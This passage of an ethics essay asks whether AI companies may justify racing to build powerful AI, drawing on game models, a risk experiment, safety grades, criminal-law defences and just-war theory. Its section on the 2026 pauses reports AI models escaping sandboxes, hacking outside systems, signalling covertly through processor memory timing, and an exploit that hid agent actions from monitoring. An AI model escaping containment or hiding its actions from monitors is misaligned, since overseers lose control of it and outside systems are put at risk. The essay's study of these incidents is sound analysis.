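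In Gan's model, a new company brings its own computers. A 2026 paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn assumes instead that the industry has a fixed pool of resources. As Gan summarises it, when more companies share that pool, more of it goes towards speed. So even if Anthropic was "just the middleman" for money that investors would have spent on AI anyway, as has been suggested, another competitor could still make the industry faster.

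### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

The idea that competition makes developers careless dates back at least to a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Direct evidence of people behaving this way is scarce, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tried to supply some in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

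Participants raced in pairs, each choosing between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved a participant forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised their risk of a setback if they went on to win or tie. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

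The results supported neither of the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The clearest result in that analysis is that the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so (p = 0.002, where p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect). The evidence that falling behind encourages Unsafe choices is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048, just under the usual limit of 0.05). If the analysis leaves out what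 participants did in the first round, the p-value rises to 0.113. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect is reversed, with a larger lead linked to slightly more Unsafe choices.

The game cannot show that people take fewer risks without a rival, because everyone in it had one. It was also very different from AI development. An Unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm the rival and billions of bystanders too. The participants were individuals playing for a few rounds, with no board, regulator or staff to restrain them.

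The result about opponents tentatively suggests that one competitor's recklessness can spread, so a developer that speeds up should expect its rivals to become somewhat less cautious. It also slightly supports Amodei's hope that responsible conduct spreads, because participants were more likely to choose Safe after their opponent had done so.

### Is any developer measurably safer?

The case most favourable to a developer is one in which a rival is certain to build, whoever finishes first prevents the other from building, and the developer's entry into the race does not make the rival more reckless. The ratio of risk averted to risk imposed is then the rival's risk divided by the developer's, whatever the developer's chance of winning. A moderate who requires a ratio of 5 would ask for evidence that the developer is five times as safe as the rival.

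In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies on their preparations for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities, in a table that Grey and Segerie (2025) reproduce in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. Anthropic had the highest score, 1.0, which earned it a D. Google DeepMind scored 0.77, a D-minus. The other five companies got an F, including the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, which both scored zero. Neither these nor any other published grades measure whether racing reduces the danger it is meant to avert.

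The institute's chair publicly criticises Anthropic, so the institute is unlikely to have favoured the company, and its ranking is some evidence that Anthropic was more careful than its competitors. But the grades cover strategies, research, monitoring and support for outside safety work, and nobody knows how to convert them into a chance of catastrophe. Two companies with very different plans might face nearly the same danger if neither plan works. The grades are also more than a year old, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its general promise to pause.

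A developer can become less careful after joining the race. OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling future AI and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team in 2024 after both leaders resigned, and according to a press report cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the team never received the promised share. Anyone who supported OpenAI because of that promise would have had to reconsider. Founders' beliefs about their own companies are no better evidence of how careful those companies will be. Musk presented xAI as a corrective to Google and OpenAI, but in the 2025 grades it scored 0.23, well below Google DeepMind and ahead of only the two Chinese companies.

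Better evidence may come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. As Gan describes it, the accord is voluntary and asks each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It does not require them to publish the results, so outsiders may not be able to compare the companies. If the accord makes the careless companies safer, the careful ones will have less danger to avert by competing with them.

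### The best case for taking part

The strongest technical argument for building frontier AI is that safety researchers need it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two reasons. Methods that work on weak systems may fail on stronger ones, so researchers have to study strong ones. Capable AI systems may also do safety research themselves. OpenAI once planned to rely on this, and Google DeepMind also hopes for it. If safety progress depends on capability progress, a pause delays both and gains less than it seems to.

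Gan's results do not answer this argument, because he models a month of safety research as adding the same amount of knowledge however capable the AI is. That assumption makes delay valuable. If most of the useful research becomes possible only near the end of AI development, an early slowdown achieves much less. If researchers learned nothing during a delay, the delay would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems.

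Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that faster development also leaves less time for research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models before the next replaces it. They also borrow Carlsmith's simple picture, in which development is safe as long as AI's capability stays below the level that people know how to handle. Tests can show that a system is about to cross that line, but they achieve little if competition prevents the developer from stopping. So the need for frontier models may be a good reason to build each generation but not to hurry to the next. It also gives a developer no reason to build its own model if safety researchers could study one just as well at a rival company.

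A developer at the frontier might also reduce the risk by influencing other companies, and Gan's model allows a rough comparison with slowing down. If all three companies raised the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, they would respond by racing faster, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to about 54%. If one company slowed down alone, the chance would fall to 57%. A developer that could persuade its rivals to make such a change by staying at the frontier would therefore reduce the risk slightly more than by holding back. The model does not estimate whether it would succeed, and persuading two competitors to devote five times as much computing power to safety would be very difficult.

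There is also good evidence that Anthropic's American competitors would not stop if it did. Karnofsky has remarked that some developers want to go fast, and Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the replacement claim is that these competitors would impose the same risk or a greater one. In Gan's model, the companies that continue after one slows down impose less risk, because they no longer have to keep up with it.

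### What China wants, and how far behind it is

For a state that fears China, the replacement claim is that the Chinese government would build dangerous AI even if the United States held back. Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had made a similar claim in 2025. They cited a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in public statements, investment or the concentration of resources that China was racing to AGI. They added that governments were spending relatively little on frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries and that anyone could download many of the leading models.

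This evidence is limited. Much of it dates from 2025, and a government that wanted to race in secret would not announce it. But the evidence on the other side is no better. Tan says that both countries are accelerating towards AGI and sacrificing safety for speed, yet his main example of lost safety work is OpenAI's superalignment team, which is not evidence about China. China may "not yet" be racing, but its leaders might decide to race because American leaders keep saying that a race is under way. If the US government caused China to race, it could not then cite Chinese racing as an independent danger that had forced it to act.

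China's technical lag is hard to express as a single number. Trump says the United States is ahead of China and everyone else. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so the two governments may disagree about who is ahead and by how much.

The lag also depends on what American companies do. Training a model on a more advanced model's answers costs much less than making the original advance, and a state can also steal a model. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reported that AI companies were generally thought to be at the second or third of five security levels, though only the fifth would keep out a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. An American company that advances the frontier with that level of security may help China sooner build the kind of system the company fears.

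If China is far behind and not trying hard to catch up, the United States can slow down for a while without losing its lead. If China is close behind, the danger of being overtaken is more serious, but a narrow lead is less likely to let the United States stop a Chinese project. Someone who wants to race because the gap is small must explain how staying a few months ahead would prevent China from building its own dangerous system. If it wouldn't, the Chinese system arrives a few months later anyway, and people everywhere face the risk from both.

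## Were there other options, and who created the emergency?

A developer that lowers the total danger by racing still acts wrongly if it had a less dangerous way to lower it. This is the necessity condition, the sixth premise of the race argument. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, separates it from proportionality, the requirement that an act do enough good to justify its harm. In his example, an enemy soldier fighting for an unjust cause is about to launch a weapon that will kill 1,000 people. The defenders have two weapons that would stop him equally well. One would cause an injury he would soon recover from, and the other would leave him in pain for life. Lifelong pain for one attacker is proportionate to saving 1,000 lives, but inflicting it is wrong because the milder weapon would also stop him. Similarly, a developer that averts fifty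 times the harm it imposes may pass the threshold and still fail the necessity condition.

McMahan compares an act only with other means to the same end, so which alternatives count depends on how a developer describes its end. If the end is to be the first to build powerful AI, staying out cannot achieve it and no alternative counts. Treaties, campaigns and slower development all count if the end is to lower the chance of catastrophe. A developer that relies on the race argument justifies endangering people on the grounds that doing so averts a catastrophe, so it has to accept that its end is to lower the chance of one.

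An alternative need not be certain to work, since McMahan includes the probability of success in the comparison. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, the risk of extinction was 18% if the developer stayed out and 15% if it joined. If the developer stayed out and campaigned for a law that would stop the rival, a one-in-six chance of success would also bring the risk down to 15%, without the developer endangering anyone.

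The campaign needs even less chance of success if risk the developer imposes counts for more than risk it fails to prevent. When the developer reduced its own system's risk to 3.2%, it only just met a required ratio of 5. Counting its own 1.6 points five times and the rival's 10 points once gives a weighted total of 18, the same as staying out, so a campaign with any chance of success would be better. If the developer's system had a risk of only 1%, the weighted total would be 12.5, and the campaign would need about a 31% chance of success.

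A company can also build and campaign at the same time, and may persuade more people because it is at the frontier. It then has to show that building adds enough to the campaign to justify the extra danger.

### What the alternatives need from others

| Alternative | What it needs from others | What a developer can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | All leading developers stop, and governments catch those who cheat | Offer to stop and accept inspection |
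| Commitment conditional on competitors | Competitors accept, and each can check on the others | Publish its terms |
| Slower or better contained development | Nothing at first, but patient investors and customers if it lasts | Begin at once |
| Safety research without frontier training | Access to models that others have built | Stop training and publish its research |
| Advocacy | Legislators or the public act | Campaign and disclose evidence of danger |

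A developer that says it continues only because others do can make a conditional commitment to stop if named competitors also stop. If they refuse, it has lost almost nothing, so until it has made the offer, it can hardly claim that a joint halt was unavailable. The commitments to delay in Anthropic's policy do not include such an offer.

Carlsmith has written that it may at some point be right for Anthropic to drop out of the race unilaterally and turn to advocacy or published safety research. He also thinks a halt and safety research depend on each other, since most proposals for a halt are meant to buy time for that research. A company that stopped training could still study models that anyone can download, but it would need a competitor's permission to study the most capable ones.

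States could also try to deter a rival from racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation and recommend deterrence only with a "perhaps". A threat to sabotage or attack a rival's project could start the kind of war they list among the dangers of racing, so deterrence may be no less harmful than racing.

### When somebody else has the better option

Sometimes only another party can take the less harmful course. A legislature could stop a careless company with a law, while another company can only compete with it. *Necessity and Other-Defence* describes two ways to apply the necessity condition in such cases. Under the agent-centred version, people must choose the least harmful of their own options, whatever anyone else could do. Under the target-centred version, which the paper defends, other parties' options count too.

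In one of the paper's cases, a careful driver loses control of his car through a freak accident. A pedestrian's only defense is to destroy the car with a grenade, which would kill the driver. But a third person can and will stop the car with spike strips, which would only injure the driver. The paper concludes that the pedestrian may not throw the grenade. But if the pedestrian cannot know that help is coming, throwing it is permissible on the available evidence.

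An AI company can therefore argue that it is permitted to compete because it has no reason to expect a law in time. This is a fair reply if the company has supported such a law. A company that lobbies against regulation has helped remove the less harmful option, so it cannot treat the lack of a law as bad luck. A government cannot give this reply about its own careless companies, because it can restrain them.

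### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models twice in 2026, although developers often describe stopping as unrealistic. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening its safeguards. In July, the company's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. There was also early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of cybersecurity danger that OpenAI calls Critical.

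The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. In one experiment, agents in separate environments exchanged information through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses. It now trains its frontier models offline, on stored copies of web pages, and calls this "the responsible approach".

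So competition did not prevent a leading company from stopping when it found a specific fault. OpenAI also adopted a safer way of training without waiting for its rivals to do so. This counts against its earlier conduct, because if offline training would have served its purpose all along, OpenAI had been imposing an unnecessary danger, whatever its competitors were doing. It could answer that it did not know how easily its models would escape, but that would excuse its training before the summer better than its training after July.

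OpenAI's eleven-day halt was too short to test what happens when one company stops for years. Rivals had little time to overtake it, and investors and staff had little reason to leave a company that expected to restart. In Gan's model, the common rule that made the three companies safest lengthened the period of greatest danger by 51 months. OpenAI stopped only until it had repaired its own containment, a much easier condition to meet than getting competitors to agree or solving the problem of controlling very capable AI.

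Outsiders also had trouble checking the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's account of the restart appeared on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed. Any competitors that had agreed to stop only while OpenAI stopped would have needed to know much sooner.

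Anthropic's pause in November covered general releases of new advanced models. This protects the public from misuse of those models, but a company can still train more capable ones during such a pause. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished safety training. If the main danger is that a model escapes before release, pausing releases does not address it.

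Efforts to coordinate had produced less by then. Amodei called for a slower pace in his September essay, and rival companies signed common terms in the White House accord that month, but none of those terms limits how fast anyone may build. The companies can evidently agree on some things, but it is unclear whether they would agree to slow down.

No leading developer has tried a lasting halt on its own, so the effect of one is unknown. Karnofsky, speaking for himself, has said that when the danger is unclear, his decision would depend on what a pause could accomplish. An announcement might persuade governments to regulate or other companies to stop, or people might laugh at it and carry on. A developer that expects to be ignored is relying on a guess about politics, and it profits if others accept that guess.

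### The choice-of-evils defence

Even when no safe alternative remains, a developer may be partly to blame for that. Criminal law has a rule for people in this position. Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, a set of proposed criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, contains a "choice of evils" defence. According to the text quoted in *Justification*, an encyclopedia article on the defence, conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid an evil is justifiable if that evil is greater than the one the law against the conduct aims to prevent. The defence is unavailable if the law deals with the situation in some other way or rules the defence out.

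Under the second part of the section, people who were reckless or negligent in creating the situation, or in judging whether their action was necessary, cannot use the defence against a charge that requires only recklessness or negligence. Being reckless means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and being negligent means missing a risk that one should have noticed. Suppose a camper recklessly starts a forest fire that threatens a town, then burns a farmer's field as a firebreak. The camper can still use the defence against a charge that requires an intention to burn the field, but not against a charge of burning it recklessly.

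This limit would remove most of the defence's value to an AI developer. Endangering people is the standard example of a wrong that someone can commit through recklessness. A developer that recklessly helped to start the race therefore could not cite the race to justify the danger it now imposes.

The comparison is only an analogy, since founding an AI company is not a crime. The Code's rule also has limited legal force. Michael Hoffheimer, in *Codifying Necessity*, reports that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any form of the defence. Hawaii adopted a close copy, but the *Choice of evils* section of the Hawaii Revised Statutes requires the harm to be "imminent". A developer that feared what a rival might build in five years would struggle to meet that requirement.

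### Robinson's firebreak and Alexander's dam

Paul Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, argues that the Code's limit is badly drafted. If sparks from a camper's defective muffler started the fire, it is unclear whether the camper must have been reckless about the muffler, the sparks, the forest, the town or the field. The limit also mentions recklessness and negligence but not intention, so, read literally, it would let someone who started the forest fire on purpose keep a defence that a careless camper loses. Some states make a different mistake. Colorado's law, for example, denied the defence to anyone whose conduct helped to create the emergency, even if they were not at fault.

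Robinson proposes to judge the two acts separately. The firebreak is justified whoever started the fire, because everyone should want the town saved. If the law denied the camper a defence, it would discourage the one person on the spot from acting, and the farmer could lawfully stop the camper from saving the town. It would also give different verdicts to two people burning the same field side by side. But the camper may still be guilty for starting the fire, depending on the camper's state of mind at that moment about the harm that would later become necessary. Someone who starts a forest fire in order to burn an enemy's field is guilty of burning the field intentionally, and someone who merely knew of the risk is guilty of burning it recklessly. The guilt is the same if a stranger lights the firebreak.

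In *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* (2013), Larry Alexander reaches much the same conclusion and calls the whole subject "a theoretical non-problem". In his example, Alice hates Ben and wants to flood his farm. She blows up a dam upstream to send water toward a town, which will be destroyed unless she diverts the water onto the farm. She then diverts it. Diverting the water is right, and arguably her duty, because she put the town in danger. She is still guilty because she blew up the dam in order to flood the farm.

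Robinson and Alexander differ over how much the outcome matters. Robinson would hold people responsible for the harm that their earlier act made necessary, and thinks convicting them only of an attempt is too lenient. Alexander thinks culpability depends on the risks people believed they were creating and their reasons for creating them. If someone recklessly starts an AI race and it happens to end safely, Alexander would find that person as culpable as if it had killed everyone. His view suits extinction better in one respect, since it allows people to assign blame before the outcome, and nobody would be left to assign it afterward.

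### How the companies came to be one another's rivals

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The next year Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI, partly because they did not trust Google and DeepMind with such a powerful technology. In 2021 a group that had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders left to found Anthropic. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. Each time, founders who distrusted an existing developer started a new one, which later founders could also distrust.

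None of the founders resembles Alice, because nobody supposes that they started a race in order to have an excuse for endangering people. Robinson would ask what they foresaw, when they started, about the danger they would later impose. The excuse that nobody could have known is weaker for each later company. OpenAI's founders could have expected Google to speed up in response, but they had no earlier example of an AI company founded as a safer alternative. Anthropic's founders had the example of OpenAI, which they were leaving. By 2023 Musk had seen both companies become competitors at the frontier, and he had helped create OpenAI, which he was now setting out to correct.

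Anthropic's founders had also helped build their rival OpenAI, where Amodei had led research. But OpenAI would have carried on after they left. Their share of the blame for the present emergency comes from their earlier work there and from whatever Anthropic added to the competition, not from everything OpenAI has done since.

The founders might defend starting their companies as a lesser evil. If their distrust was justified and a more careful competitor would lower the danger, they were not reckless in starting one. That defence has to meet the necessity condition as it applied then, when there were more alternatives. A halt in 2015 or 2021 would have needed the agreement of fewer companies, with less money at stake, than a halt in 2026. The founders may also have expected to stop if they could not make their AI safe, which would make them less culpable. Anthropic's 2023 promise is some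 evidence of such a plan. Anyone who founds a company with the same plan today knows that Anthropic withdrew the promise within three years.

Governments can create emergencies too, and one of Alexander's distinctions applies to them. If a gunman taunts a farmer into drawing first, the farmer is a wrongdoer and the gunman may defend himself. If the gunman instead pretends to draw, the farmer reaches for his gun out of reasonable fear, and a gunman who pretended recklessly is guilty of reckless homicide if he then shoots the farmer. An American government that exaggerated China's efforts and announced a race to dominate China might frighten Chinese leaders into racing. Their response would then be more like the frightened farmer's than the taunted farmer's. The comparison leaves out the people of other countries, who provoked neither side and whom both would endanger.

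### Wrong to continue, or permitted but in debt?

If a developer helped to create the emergency, it might be barred from using that emergency as a justification, and so have to stop. Alternatively, it might be allowed to continue if its participation now passes every other test, but be to blame for the situation and owe more to the people it endangers. Russell Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, finds a similar division over defendants who create the conditions for their own defence. Criminal law mostly takes the first approach, on the principle that such people have "unclean hands", while most theorists take the second.

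The first conclusion would make the public bear the consequences of the founders' fault. Suppose two companies have equally safe systems, and either could greatly reduce the danger from a reckless rival. If only the company whose founders did not help start the race may act, and that company fails, people lose protection because of what the other company's founders did years ago. They have more reason to want the danger reduced than to want the company with blameless founders to reduce it.

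But the second conclusion is attractive partly because Robinson and Alexander would punish the earlier act. Nobody punishes the founders of AI companies for starting a race, and many of them have become very rich. If they are simply allowed to continue, the next group of founders can expect the same treatment, and the number of competitors grows. Robinson acknowledges that denying the defence might deter some people from creating an emergency, but he rejects this approach because it also discourages them from putting the emergency right. Without some penalty for the earlier act, his solution would lose much of its deterrent effect.

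The second conclusion is still the better one, provided that the additional duties are real. The first is a duty to help end the danger. Alice arguably must save the town, whereas a passer-by who had no part in the flood might only be permitted to. Similarly, a developer that helped start the race may have a duty to work for a halt, while an uninvolved company would not. But this duty does not lower the threshold. Alexander notes that a duty to rescue your own child from a trolley does not let you turn it towards five workers. In the same way, a duty to end the race does not let a developer impose any danger it likes in the attempt.

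Fault also changes which alternatives a developer may reject. The necessity condition normally takes account of how much an option would burden the person acting. But McMahan recognises a separate justification for letting unavoidable harm fall on whoever is responsible for making it unavoidable. A company that helped to cause the emergency therefore cannot reject a slower or safer course because it would lose customers or its shares would fall. The company and its owners should bear those losses before the public bears any additional risk. The necessity condition is harder for a culpable company to meet because it must consider some options that an innocent company could reject as too expensive.

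A third duty is to compensate. Robinson mentions the legal scholar George Fletcher's proposal to let people at fault keep the choice-of-evils defence but make them pay for the damage. Even a blameless developer might owe something. *Compensating beneficiaries* considers what is owed to innocent people harmed as a lesser evil, including those who also benefit from the act. It points out that an act justified as the lesser evil overall may not be the lesser evil for each person. People whose own risk rises, such as the 90-year-old woman who would have died before a slower rival finished, have the strongest claim.

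Because nobody could collect compensation after an extinction, developers would have to pay it beforehand. They could fund safety research that they do not control, pay for inspectors, or hand over part of their profits while the danger lasts. These payments would not give them permission to endanger anyone, since the people at risk have not agreed to accept money for it. But they would at least stop those who started the race from gaining from the emergency they cite.

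## Who may decide that the threshold has been reached, and when does the permission end?

Suppose a man correctly works out that his neighbour is a murderer and locks him in a cellar for twenty years. A court might have imposed the same sentence, but the man had no authority to do so. Similarly, a developer's project might avert enough danger to pass the threshold, and by the least harmful means available, yet the developer might have no right to make that judgement for everyone it endangers. The seventh premise of the race argument is that it does have that right.

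Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, comes close to rejecting this premise. He thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person, and that ideally no single government would be either, though he is less sure that this is feasible. But he does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down unilaterally, which leaves the company, for now, to judge whether its own conduct is justified.

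### A judge who owns shares

We expect a judge who owns shares in a company to withdraw from its lawsuits, but the people who decide whether an AI project is safe enough often own part of the company that would profit from it. When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, a reader asked why he felt comfortable taking shares, since he could lose a huge sum if he concluded that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, and thought it was worst for the company's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. He decided to accept the shares, partly so that he could donate money and partly for his own freedom and family, but said he might give them up later.

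Another Anthropic employee replied that shares had almost no effect on their own decisions, and that friends, status and a reluctance to hurt people's feelings influenced their judgement far more. Someone else pointed out that people do not notice everything that influences them. A third participant saw an advantage in owning shares, because an employee who argues for a costly safety measure is more persuasive if colleagues know that the employee would lose money too.

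If the employee is right about friends and status, giving up shares would not make insiders impartial, which is a further reason to want an outside judge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) bars organisations with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its Risk Reports. It also bars individual reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who normally make the final decision, are not subject to any such rule.

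A developer with no money at stake could still be too confident. In *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander defends the rule against assassination on the grounds that most people who think they can foresee a good result cannot. The same may be true of developers. Suppose a hundred people are certain that breaking a rule would help, and only twenty are right. Each should put their own chance of being right at about 20%, unless they can point to something that sets them apart other than their certainty, which all hundred share.

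### One optimist is enough

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly saying that they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate a problem that arises when any one of several people can do something that affects everyone. Even if they all want what is best for everyone, the one who most overestimates the benefits will go ahead.

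If each of *N* people has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be beneficial, and anyone who makes that mistake acts on it, the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With ten people and a 10% chance of error each, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 65%. With twenty people, it rises to 88%.

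These figures assume that people make their mistakes independently. AI developers read the same research and hire from the same small group of experts, so they may often make the same mistakes. If they always did, the chance would stay at 10% however many developers there were. Bostrom and his co-authors also assume that the act has the same value whoever does it. A developer that claims to be safer than its rivals rejects that assumption.

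But that claim matters only once a rival is going to build. Suppose ten companies are considering building superintelligence, nobody has begun, and it would be a mistake for anyone to begin. There is a 65% chance that at least one begins by mistake. If one does, the others can truthfully say that someone will build it anyway. So the most optimistic company's misjudgement can make the replacement claim true for all the rest.

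One remedy is for each company to demand more evidence than it would if it were the only one deciding. In one version of the model, estimates of the benefit are typically off by 1. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. If two people could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* similarly argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the problem. This gives a moderate reason to set the threshold higher when many developers are each judging for themselves.

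Requiring everyone's agreement to halt creates the reverse problem, because one mistaken developer can block a beneficial halt. If ten developers must all agree, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking the halt harmful, there is a 65% chance that it fails.

### The cost of waiting for permission

A developer can reply that waiting for someone else to decide can also harm people. In the worked example, a developer that reduced the risk from its own system to 3.2% would lower the total risk of extinction from 18% to 11.6%, saving about 510 million lives in expectation. If those figures are right and the developer stays out because no proper authority has ruled, the people it could have protected remain in greater danger. Few people would blame a passer-by with no official authority for breaking down a door to reach a child in a burning house.

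History offers some support for this reply. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Bostrom and colleagues recognise that most people with access to the documents presumably thought a leak would do harm, so a vote among them would have gone against leaking. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* presses this objection and cites their admission that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that a wider group of voters might have supported Ellsberg.

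The passer-by has seconds to decide, cannot ask the child's parents, and steps aside when the firefighters arrive. These facts justify acting without authority for a short time. OpenAI started in 2015, so AI developers have had more than a decade to ask governments and the public to decide. A developer that has spent that time seeking an outside decision has a much better claim to judge for itself in the meantime than a developer that has avoided one.

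### Who else could judge?

| Arrangement | Who assesses the danger | Who can stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| External review | Experts chosen by the company | The company |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders who work inside the company | The company, unless it gives them that power |
| Legislation | A regulator or a court | The state, within its own borders |
| Democratic authorisation | Voters or their representatives | The state, within its own borders |

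Anthropic requires a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that the public could not properly assess it, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Together, the reviewers see almost everything, and they may publish their criticisms. But they have no veto, and Anthropic has not promised that they will finish before its board and the Trust consider the report. So they might not expose a mistake until after the company has acted on it.

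Reviewers of a single company also can't fully judge the race argument. They can examine the risk that Anthropic imposes, but not the rivals' systems and plans that determine how much risk it averts. An evaluator organisation with staff inside several companies could compare them. Embedded evaluators could also check whether a company keeps its promises between reports, and verify repairs like those OpenAI made to its safeguards. But evaluators who spend years inside a company may make friends there and come under the same social pressure that Anthropic's employee described.

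Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers, deciding which of them must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. This would take the judgement away from Anthropic and replace many separate decisions with one. But national laws can recreate the unilateralist's curse among states. If each government decides for itself, the most optimistic one will permit what the others forbid, which is why Anthropic also wants countries to harmonise their rules.

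A regulator's authority must also come from somewhere. Häggström thinks that legitimate collective consent would require elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and voters who understand it well. In August 2025 he wrote that neither condition held. The Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Carlsmith had not signed it when readers asked him, although he supports the right kind of global ban. He was unsure what public support a safe technology should need beyond ordinary democratic decision-making.

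People who lost such a vote would keep their right not to be endangered. A vote would still give the decision to people who bear the risk and can later remove officials who misjudged it. But Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk, and their vote could authorise a project that endangers the whole world.

An agreement among developers would be even less representative. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to those able to carry out a project excludes people who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among AI companies would leave out everyone who chose not to found one because the technology seemed too dangerous.

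### Britain's excuse for bombing cities

Leaders have most often claimed in wartime that an emergency entitles them to endanger innocent people. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer developed the best-known account of when they may be right. He calls such a case a "supreme emergency", and the danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. An ordinary defeat is not enough even if it is close, and neither is a horrifying danger that is still remote. Even when both conditions hold, leaders may not attack innocent people while they have other ways of winning.

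Walzer applies this to Britain, which in late 1940 began aiming its bombers at the centres of German cities. British raids killed some 300,000 Germans during the war, most of them civilians. The bombers could not reliably hit anything smaller than a fairly large city at night. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that reached and attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Yet bombers were Britain's only means of attacking Germany. Walzer argues that from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, with Hitler's armies winning everywhere, a British leader could justifiably wager the certain crime of killing innocents against the "immeasurable evil" of a Nazi victory, though the leader would still be committing a crime.

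In July 1942 Prime Minister Winston Churchill said that when Britain was fighting alone, it had planned to win by bombing, but that Russian successes and the entry of the United States had since opened up "other possibilities". For Walzer, this meant that Britain no longer had an excuse for the raids. They continued until 1945, and most of the civilians they killed died after the emergency was over. Air Marshal Arthur Harris and others now defended the raids as a way to end the war sooner and with fewer deaths. Walzer rejects that defence even if the claim was true, because only the danger of a disastrous defeat can override the rights of the innocent. On his account, a leader whose permission has lapsed must stop, even if continuing would save lives overall.

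The British public did not authorise the bombing in any real sense. In a 1941 poll, only 45% of people in central London wanted reprisal raids, compared with about three-quarters in some rural areas that German bombers had barely touched, although Churchill claimed that an overwhelming majority of Londoners would vote against an agreement to stop bombing all cities. A government also cannot rely on public support for a danger it has described falsely, and as late as 1944 most British people believed that the raids were aimed only at military targets.

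### Objections to the supreme emergency

Walzer thinks an individual whose life is in danger may attack only the attacker, yet he would let a political community kill innocent people to survive, and he admits he may not be able to explain the difference. Critics object that he condemns terrorism without exception, although the early British raids were deliberate attacks on civilians for a political purpose. *The supreme emergency of war* (2014) argues that if supreme emergencies exist, war should be justifiable only in those situations, which would make them part of the ordinary case for fighting instead of a rare exception within it.

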